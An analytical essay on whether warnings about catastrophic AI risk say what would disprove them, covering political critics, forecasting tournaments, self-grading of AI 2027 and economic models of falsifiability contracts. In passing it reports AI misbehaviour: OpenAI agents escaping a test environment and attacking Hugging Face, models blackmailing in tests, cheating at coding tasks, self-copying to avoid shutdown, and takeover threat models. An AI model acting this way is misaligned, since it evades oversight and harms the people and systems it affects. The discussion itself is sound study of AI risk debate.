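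In the model of a warner's reputation, K is the credibility that a warner loses by withholding a criterion. With G at 2 and L at 5, a warner should name a criterion if the chance that somebody declares it met is below 0.29 when K is 0, or below 0.71 when K is 3. A warner who puts that chance at 0.5 would therefore be right to withhold the criterion if K is 0, but would be making a bad mistake if K is 3.

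A direct experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give two groups the same warning and tell only one group what the warner would accept as evidence against it. Measuring trust then would give an estimate of K. Half of each group could next read that the feared event had happened, and the other half that it had not. This would show whether stating the criterion makes a false alarm more or less damaging.

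Without such results, the case for K rests on ordinary reasoning. A listener who can't check a warning has to rely on the warner's character, expertise and motives, and a critic who wants to discredit the warning will naturally attack those. Much of the response to warnings about AI has taken this form.

### Have the AI warnings already failed?

Critics say both that nobody can test warnings about AI and that the warnings have already proved false. No single claim can be both untestable and proved false, but both criticisms can be true of a movement if one member predicts a catastrophe by a date that passes without one and another member refuses to give a date.

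Many of the predictions that people are accused of getting wrong were never made. In 2024 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said that people were starting to discount AI safety advocates because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. But a person who wants a law covering models above a certain size hasn't predicted that every such model will be catastrophic. Even real predictions may not be due for years. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say that forecast has failed until 2043, though an impatient listener may think it both untestable and already wrong.

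David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a more careful case on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released its model GPT-5. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as saying that "Doomer narratives were wrong." In the full post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become superintelligent. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming specialised. He added that "this could change".

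Sacks was therefore treating the warnings as testable, and he said which observation he thought had refuted them. But he also chose the deadline, which weakens his argument. Suppose someone who expected a rapid take-off thought there was only a 10% chance that one company would be well ahead by August 2025, while a sceptic put it at 2%. Close competition then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92, which is weak evidence against the take-off. If the believer had said 50%, the ratio would be 0.51, and Sacks would have had a good point. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others had published that April, placed the runaway phase in 2027, so close competition in 2025 did not contradict it. People who had warned without giving dates were in a poor position to complain that Sacks had supplied one.

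Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever people can, "effectively proven wrong". One disappointing release could not prove the idea wrong, and METR's later estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic shows that progress did not stall.

### How the warners responded

After GPT-5 came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reprints the opening of the resulting article for MIT Technology Review. Most of the interviewees said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. "Thank God we have more time," the researcher Jeffrey Ladish said. But they remained as committed as ever. Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest."

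Expecting AGI later lowers the estimated danger over the next few years, even if the estimate of the eventual danger stays the same. Suppose a warner thinks that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and that it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe when it does. The chance of catastrophe in the next five years is then 10%. If the warner extends the ten years to 14, that chance falls to about 7%. The interviewees could have told their critics roughly how much the disappointing model had changed their estimates.

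Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". That is a fair reply to people who mock the warners for expecting AGI next year, since a machine that people can't control would be dangerous whenever it arrived. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argued that AGI would deserve a lot of work even if it were 30 years away. But defending warners against the charge of a false alarm in this way leaves them more open to the criticism that nobody can check what they say.

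### Attacks on the warners' motives

Other critics argue that people warn about AI because doing so benefits them. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Sacks's claim that a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors had caused public distrust of AI.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, suspects the AI companies instead. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he compares them with the tobacco firms that answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future extinction to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only they can control what they have made. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, and that none of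 them observed it. In the months that followed, European officials pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

The broken moratorium is good evidence that some executives didn't let the warnings constrain them. It is weaker evidence that they didn't believe the warnings, because a company that fears a technology may still build it if it expects its rivals to. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked than made a secret agreement. His explanation also doesn't cover people who warn of catastrophe but have nothing to sell.

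Stating a criterion would partly answer him. A company that warned of catastrophe only for its own advantage would have little reason to promise to withdraw the warning if a criterion were met, unless it was sure nobody could meet it.

### Trump's "hoax"

In the second week of September 2026, researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of that or a similar risk, ranging from 10% to 99.99%, and adds that there is no scientific way to calculate it. Hinton, whose figure is 10 to 20%, called such numbers "a wild guess". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build better AI, and a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents.

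Two days later, President Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Kayser-Bril had argued that the warnings protect the companies' profits, while Trump argued that acting on them would destroy the companies. A critic who only wants to question a warner's motives can use either argument without any evidence about the danger.

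A week later Trump added that such warnings had already proved wrong. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes him saying that the people now warning about AI were the same people who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years" because of global warming. He also said, falsely, that the planet had been cooling. The twelve years probably come from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that emissions would have to fall by almost half by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. Campaigners and politicians turned this into a countdown to disaster. Even in that version, the twelve years had not passed by 2026. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose calls for restraint Trump was resisting, had not made the prediction.

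The order of events suggests that stating in advance what would disprove the warnings wouldn't have prevented any of this. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025, seven months before Sacks announced that the warnings had failed, so Trump's opposition can't have been a response to that failure. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) gives more convincing reasons for it, including competition with China, a booming stock market, and the construction of data centres and power plants that Trump regards as his achievement. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections.

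Trump's tone then softened. Reuters reported in early November that he had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, though he still opposed "any form of robust regulation". It is unclear what changed his tone, but the warnings he had called a hoax in September had not obviously become easier to test.

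A criterion might have mattered more to people with no stake in the argument. If warners had said before August 2025 how far apart they expected the leading companies to be, a reporter could have compared Sacks's claim with their forecasts. The passage the Associated Press quoted from Amodei's essay comes closer to this than most warnings because it gives a time frame. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". That period will be over by September 2027, but if the internet is still working normally, people will disagree about whether a swarm could have taken it over. To settle that, they would need to know which test of the agents' abilities Amodei would accept.

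## What have the two sides of the AI risk debate said would change their minds?

Dario Amodei gave a time frame for his warning about a swarm of AI agents, but no agreed test. Many people who warn about AI give neither. Critics have complained about this for years, usually without saying what would change their own minds. But a few people on each side have said specifically what would change theirs, and some of the events they named have now happened.

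### The complaint about missing predictions

In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found, announced that it would campaign for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied in an online comment. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% without a global pause, while he put it below 20%. He was frustrated that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the disaster. If they understood AI well enough to be that confident, he argued, they should be able to make earlier predictions that other people could check. As far as he knew, MIRI had not produced one major confirmed prediction in 20 years.

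By November 2025 Barnett had co-founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and critics were telling him and his partners that their work would destroy the world. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by attacking *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained with anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and that once these AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

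Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about current training methods should predict something about current systems. They call a theory that makes testable predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable", though they say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and that each time the two said their theory had been compatible with the new evidence all along.

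The essay also compares the warners' reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. Nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot, even though one could say that most possible reasons for sharing cookies are not generous.

Barnett and colleagues later call the book's case "fundamentally untestable", which is a stronger charge than saying it lacks predictions about today's systems. The weaker charge is better, because a warning that people can test only by building a superintelligence is practically unfalsifiable, but some possible observations would still contradict it.

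### Is the ending easier to predict than the path?

Yudkowsky's usual answer is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Barnett called this a cop-out, since forecasts normally get less accurate the further ahead they reach. Other people in the 2024 exchange defended Yudkowsky's answer with examples. Chemists can often say which stable compounds a reaction will end with, but not which short-lived ones will form first. Leonardo da Vinci guessed from watching birds that people would fly one day, without knowing what a working machine would look like. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but the chance of it still being intact after an hour is about one in a billion billion.

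The answer is sometimes right, but physicists are sure about the atom because they know its decay rate, and the same rate gives a 50% chance of decay in the first minute and 75% within two. Anyone with a detector and a few thousand such atoms could check those figures within an hour. A forecaster who can't name the minute can still give a probability for each one. Another participant compared the warners to an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth. The astronomer may not know the asteroid's colour, but can say where telescopes should see it on the way.

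Barnett replied that chemists have strong theory and evidence for expecting a reaction to settle into a particular state. He had seen no comparable argument that AI would lead to one particular outcome almost regardless of how people developed it. This is the main point in dispute. If nobody can predict how AI will develop, someone who is 80% confident of extinction has to show that it hardly matters who builds the AI, how they train it or how gradually it improves. Reasoning like Da Vinci's supports the weaker claim that intelligence far beyond ours is possible, which Barnett doesn't dispute.

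One participant offered a better excuse for people who warn of catastrophe, saying that the predictable signs might appear only when it was too late to prevent disaster. That would explain why nobody can name a test that would give a result in time, but it would also mean that only argument supports the 80% figure.

### What the warners have already got right

Some people who warn about AI reply that their earlier predictions have held up. By 2009, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was already forecasting human-level AI for the 2020s. Forecasting tournaments provide more systematic evidence that people who expected fast progress were closer to the truth.

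In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to be settled. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

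Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, similarly concluded that superforecasters and the general public most underestimated AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts' forecasts were somewhat better, and those of AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

How far the warners' success in predicting rapid progress supports their warning depends on which view it is compared with. Suppose a listener gives a probability of 0.20 to powerful AI arriving soon and being catastrophic, 0.30 to it arriving soon and going well, and 0.50 to it not arriving soon. Suppose also that rapid progress had a probability of 0.8 on either of the first two views and 0.2 on the third. After seeing rapid progress, the listener should give the three views 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20. The warning has become more probable because the third view has become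 less probable, but the odds between the first two views are still 2 to 3. Barnett holds the second view, so the warners' successful prediction gives him no reason to move toward theirs.

The tournament results support the same conclusion. The accuracy of participants' short-run forecasts was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risk of extinction.

The warners have also been less accurate about how AI would develop than about whether it would. People in the 2024 exchange recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program, had dismissed the neural networks that now dominate the field, and had played down the importance of computing power.

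### No contest until an AI could win

Barnett and colleagues think that the behaviour of current models is direct evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Millions of people use these systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained the models to sound friendly, so friendly talk is weak evidence of what the models would do with more power. They also argue that engineers can test their ideas only before AI becomes able to defeat humanity, but those ideas have to work on the first try afterwards.

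S.K., a commenter on the forum LessWrong, went through the essay line by line and made the argument more specific. S.K. argued that no existing model could survive without human help or take over the world, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. S.K. added that today's most advanced models are probably aware when people are testing them.

The two sides disagree about how often people would catch a dangerous model plotting, and an example with made-up numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that current models have dangerous aims, and suppose people would almost never mistake a harmless model for a plotting one. If people would catch a dangerous model only 5% of the time, because it has no reason to act yet, finding no plots lowers the listener's estimate from 20% to about 19%. If they would catch it 60% of the time, the estimate falls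 to about 9%. Barnett and colleagues write as if the chance of catching it were high, and S.K. as if it were low. Neither gives a number, though researchers could estimate one by training models to have hidden aims and measuring how often ordinary users or monitors notice.

Warners who argue that the real test lies ahead are also limited in what they can claim as support. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour in existing AIs, including blackmail in a test, cheating at coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say these look just like what their theory predicts. If so, they should become somewhat less worried if a series of more capable models did none of these things.

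Barnett and colleagues dispute the list on other grounds, saying that all six kinds of behaviour are recognisably human and so fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. S.K. objects that some models also become preoccupied with spirals, which is hard to explain as a human drive. S.K. adds that human drives offer little reassurance, since ordinary people have taken part in genocide. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay thought that a superintelligent person would be dangerous too, because people want different things. If S.K. and the commenter are right, even a clear finding that AIs have human-like drives wouldn't show whether AIs are safe.

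Another commenter there defended arguing from logic instead of experiment. If a person can work out a strategy an AI could use to deceive its trainers, the commenter argued, there is reason to fear that a future AI will work it out too, even if current models can't. That is a fair reason to worry, but it doesn't establish how likely future systems are to adopt the strategy or whether developers would notice in time. Evidence should eventually help answer both questions.

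Barnett and colleagues also reject the sharp line between before and after. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to shut off easily but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can see problems and fix them. A critic of the essay replied that developers do learn from today's systems, but mostly learn that AIs keep misbehaving in ways nobody expected. The critic comes close to giving a criterion for changing a warner's mind. If these surprises are evidence of danger, a warner could say how much it would reassure them to see developers begin to predict their models' failures before release.

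### Dead within six months, or nearly safe

A commenter in a 2023 forum discussion said they would put the chance of doom below 1% if AI became able to write non-trivial scientific papers in physics and mathematics and people were not all dead within six months. They would also conclude that something was "very deeply wrong" with their model of the world. The commenter reasoned that AI able to do such research cheaply would speed up science enormously, including AI research, and that even mediocre papers would be enough because there would be so many of them.

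Few people who warn of catastrophe have staked so much on a single test, but another participant immediately objected that it ruled out too little. AI might write papers for years without advancing research much, the participant argued, and still become dangerous later. Suppose the commenter began with a 50% chance of doom, and 30% of that chance came from scenarios that take longer than six months. Surviving the six months would then lower the estimate only to 23%. For the estimate to fall below 1%, the slow scenarios could make up no more than about 1% of the original chance of doom.

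A third participant doubted that any single experiment could lower a warner's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 20% to below 1%. That drop requires a result about 25 times as likely if the warning is wrong as if it is right. The participant couldn't think of an experiment that had a realistic chance of producing such a result and wasn't itself extremely dangerous.

The research half of the condition has now been met, at least for mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The Record reported in December that an internal Claude model had found new results on lattice cryptography, which Anthropic published in four papers with computer-checked proofs. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as for either of the two previous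 years. Its programme committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems.

It is harder to say when the six months began. They end in May 2027 if counted from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but may already be over if counted from the first AI-written paper that a mathematician would call non-trivial. The commenter also required physics, and later explained that the papers should build on one another coherently. When someone offered an example in 2023, the commenter rejected it because it was in another field and the AI had needed too much help.

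Other participants had warned that "non-trivial" was too vague. One suggested a sharper criterion, a paper written purely by AI that solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven famous questions, which include the Riemann hypothesis. So even this version, which sounded extravagant in 2023, has largely come true, and the only thing left to argue about is the word "purely". If everyone is still alive next summer, the commenter ought to lower their estimate a great deal. But nobody else agreed to the criterion, so critics can't use it to show that Yudkowsky or MIRI should lower theirs.

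### What would move each group of forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt to find out what would change people's minds (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read each other's arguments, debated in pairs on video calls, and looked for events that would change their estimates and whose outcomes would be known by 2030.

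Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing government and public attention to AI risk rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

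Participants produced about 250 ideas for informative events. For the most promising ones, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe should be if the event didn't happen. The table gives each group's median answers for seven events.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
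|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that a theoretical solution to alignment exists | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers formally declare war and fight for a year | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
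| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 17% | 23% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 24% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

Both groups could say what would change their minds. The concerned participants would be far less worried if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. The sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk about tenfold if AI showed dangerous abilities in practice. The new estimate would still look small, but several sceptics regarded even 1% as a high risk, so the increase could matter for policy.

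But the evidence that mattered to each group meant little to the other. An accepted theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' median unchanged. For each group, the most informative event expected by 2030 was people like themselves changing their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat this as a sign that surprising new information had emerged. That is sensible for one person, but no superforecaster will change their mind if they are all waiting for the others to do so first.

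The sceptics' low starting estimate also limits how much they can expect any test to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates must equal their current one. The researchers therefore compared each question with the most informative one possible, which would reveal whether AI causes a catastrophe. The typical participant's best question was 5 to 10% as informative.

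One of the best questions for reducing disagreement between the groups was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The medians in the table don't show all of this effect, because participants would react differently from one another.

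In the mathematics row, AI solving new problems was close to a decisive test for the forum commenter, provided that people survived it. In the structured debate, neither group expected this event to change its estimate much. The concerned participants gave it only a 10% chance of happening by 2030, and the sceptics 20%, so judging by the results of 2026, both probably underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Both groups can accept those results and still disagree about extinction almost exactly as before.

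These figures are rough. There were only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and they spent no more than ten minutes on most questions. When the concerned group first gave a quick estimate of the chance of catastrophe if AI killed increasing numbers of people, the median was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the question, it was 17%. On the first estimate, such deaths would be a reason for more concern, but on the second they would be a reason for slightly less, perhaps because disasters on that scale would force governments to act. Someone who warns of catastrophe and is asked for a criterion on the spot could easily misjudge whether an event should raise or lower their concern.

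### A disagreement about later dates

The groups disagreed less about the distant future. Both thought that AI would probably exceed human performance at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. An uneventful 2030 would be little evidence about which date was more accurate.

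In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, then compared arguments that reached optimistic conclusions about existential risk with those that reached pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and causes, such as whether people could recover from a failure of control, but rarely about current facts. Evidence could in principle settle these disagreements, but it would have to go beyond the facts both sides already accept.

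The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a later panel of experts who put the chance of a catastrophe linked to AI at 0.3% before 2030 and 2% before 2050. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones, because the people, the dates and the definition of catastrophe all differ. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first repeat of a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, which its panel had answered in the summer of 2025. Repeating a question shows whether people changed their estimates as events unfolded, even if they never said beforehand what would change their minds.

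### Grading *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors filled *AI 2027*, their scenario of runaway improvement in AI during that year, with dated predictions that other people could compare with events. They then graded the predictions themselves. They check whether events are roughly following the scenario and adjust their forecast to be faster or slower.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three. The best score on a test in which models repair real software rose from 72% to only 74.5% by the middle of 2025, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion.

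The authors also judged that the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas their scenario put one company three to nine months ahead of the others. David Sacks, who had cited close competition as evidence against a runaway, was closer to the truth on this point than the scenario was.

Outside forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey designed partly to track the view of AI behind the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

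*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate of actual progress to between 70 and 90% of the pace the scenario predicted. It named the prediction about public attention to AI as the biggest error, because the survey chosen to measure attention showed no increase, although the update held that AI had plainly become more prominent. It also conceded that China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the level of security described in the scenario.

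The authors are more open about failed predictions than most warners or sceptics, but their grades depend on their own choices. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 or 84%. They preferred the category average, which was lower, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less important. By the middle of the year they had dropped some old predictions, including the software test they had done badly on, so part of the apparent improvement may come from grading a different list.

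It is also unclear what would show that the method had failed. A year of slow progress changes the dates but not the story. The authors would reconsider if events were "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they don't say how far events would have to veer. In February they expected that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with confidence whether the runaway would begin in 2027.

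Above all, the grades measure how fast AI is improving. The scenario is frightening because of what its AIs do once they are powerful, and software scores and company revenue provide almost no evidence about how powerful AIs would behave. Someone could accept every grade and still expect them to do as people ask.

### What Jacob Coxon left unanswered

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, which was what people are supposed to do about the danger. Forlini did not ask what would show that Coxon was wrong.

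Forlini also called the post vague and wanted emails, screenshots and examples of companies ignoring signs of danger. Such documents would have made the warning easier to check, but they would all have been evidence for it, and Coxon could have published them without saying what would make him less worried. His deadline doesn't tell us that either, because he said that AI *could* kill everyone by 2030, which is compatible with the decade passing without a catastrophe. Few journalists who report on these warnings seem to ask what would count against them, so people who issue warnings without saying so may not notice the omission.

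### Would the sceptics pass the same test?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, argued in a 2023 essay that AI would save the world. He called the fear of extinction unscientific and asked what its testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. But he also argued that the fear is a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and has no desires of its own. In that case, nothing an AI did could be evidence for the fear, so his own position was no easier to test than the one he criticised. He could have named something an AI might do that would show people had lost control of it, whether or not it had desires.

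Yudkowsky had put a similar challenge to sceptics years earlier. In a 2017 essay, he described a conference where several prominent researchers said human-level AI was a long way off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One doubted that a robot could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other was confident that no program would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to.

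The prediction about the puzzles was a good one, with a number and a date, and it held for the two years. Programs reached about 90% later in 2019. Yudkowsky was more interested in the silence, which suggested to him that the researchers had not based their confidence on a detailed picture of what AI could soon do. Barnett made much the same complaint about MIRI seven years later.

Barnett and colleagues' own case rests on the claim that developers can make AI safe by releasing it, observing problems and fixing them. They cite the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5, but they don't say what failures would make them doubt that this will keep working. OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted test environment before attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. An optimist can say that people noticed the problem and survived it, as one would hope in the middle stage between weak and unstoppable AI. Someone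 who warns of catastrophe can say that a newer, more capable model did something worse than the older ones had. To test one view against the other, the optimists would have to predict how often such escapes will happen after the fixes and how serious they will be.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan hold a view that is easier to test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Mathematical proofs don't count against their view, because a proof is about as checkable as an answer can be. It would count against them if AI became as good at open-ended work, such as managing a project or choosing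 what to research, as it is at proofs, or if a large jump in capability transformed whole industries within months, before the organisations in them had time to adapt.

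## Can a criterion be written that meets these objections?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan hold a view that events could contradict. A government could demand the same of everyone who warns of catastrophe, by refusing to listen to anyone who won't say what would prove them wrong. That rule would separate good warnings from bad ones only if people who knew nothing about a danger found it harder to follow than people who knew a lot.

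### Paying for a theory that could fail

*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2011) shows that people who know nothing might meet a demand for a falsifiable theory as easily as experts do. In the paper's model, Alice wants to hire an expert, and Bob may be an expert or a fraud. Alice pays only for a falsifiable theory, meaning one that rules out some event. If that event happens, Bob pays a fine larger than his fee.

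Suppose an urn holds balls of ten colours and Alice will draw one. Bob is paid 10 to name a colour that he says cannot be drawn, and he is fined 80 if Alice draws it. If Bob is an expert who has looked inside the urn, he names the rarest colour. At most a tenth of the balls are that colour, so he expects to lose no more than 8 in fines and gain at least 2 overall. If Bob is a fraud, he picks a colour at random. Whatever the urn contains, his colour has a one in ten chance of being drawn, so he also expects to gain 2. A fine above 100 would deter the fraud, but it would also deter an expert who had found equal numbers of every colour.

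More data doesn't help Alice, even if she records forever whether each day is wet or dry. Bob can divide the future into blocks of 10 days, 11 days, 12 days and so on. For each block, he tosses a coin once per day to write down an exact sequence of wet and dry days, and declares that sequence impossible. His theory can always be refuted, because another forbidden sequence always lies ahead. But the first block has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, the second has 1 in 2,048, and the chance that any block ever matches is at most 1 in 512, whatever the weather does. Bob could therefore accept a fine 500 times the fee. For a larger fine, he would start with longer blocks.

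Olszewski and Sandroni made the fraud's task as hard as they could. Alice never stops testing, the fine has no upper limit, and Bob, the fraud, judges every plan by its worst possible outcome, yet he still profits. A warner can likewise offer a disconfirmation criterion that risks almost nothing, such as "I will withdraw my warning if the three largest AI companies all close by June."

### Fining the merely improbable

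Alice does better with one kind of "refutation contract". She pays Bob at the start and fines him if something happens that is very unlikely under his own theory, even if the theory allows it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and gave the example that one swan of another colour refutes "all swans are white".

Alice watches swans one at a time. On any theory, a long enough run of white swans followed by a black one is improbable. She asks Bob for his theory and works out the smallest number of white swans for which the theory implies at most a 1% chance of seeing that many or more before the first black one. If Bob says that nine in ten swans are white, the number is 44. Alice then pays him 0.05, and fines him 1 if the first black swan appears after 44 or more white ones.

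An expert who is right loses less than 0.01 on average, so he takes the contract. A fraud who assumes the worst refuses it, because no matter how he picks a theory at random, some run of white swans is long enough to count against nearly all the theories he might have picked. Olszewski and Sandroni also prove that Alice can't get this result by rewarding Bob when events agree with his theory.

They admit that the contract catches frauds only on those peculiar runs of swans. A fraud who isn't worried about seeing a black swan after a thousand white ones would sign it. In practice, asking a warner how probable the criterion is on their own view and on the rival view is much more useful than asking whether it could conceivably be met.

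### Experts who can find out more

Whitmeyer and Zhang reply in *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2023) that ordinary falsifiability works if a real expert can pay to learn more. In their example there are two possible outcomes, and Bob must say which one will not happen. He receives a fee of 250 and pays a fine of 600 if that outcome happens. A real expert can pay 50 to run a test that gives the right answer three times in four.

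A fraud can't run the test, so he tosses a coin and expects to lose 50 (250 − 300). An expert who starts out undecided runs the test, is wrong a quarter of the time, and expects to gain 50 (250 − 150 − 50). An expert who is already at least two-thirds sure can skip the test and expect to gain at least as much. Alice can therefore set the fine high enough to deter frauds but not experts.

This depends on the fraud being as pessimistic as before. A fraud who is 90% sure of a baseless opinion expects to gain 190, so he signs. Whitmeyer and Zhang acknowledge that if Alice doesn't know what an uninformed Bob believes, no contract can attract every expert and repel every fraud. She can repel most frauds if experts are able to learn almost anything at a finite price. But people on either side of arguments about catastrophes usually have strong opinions.

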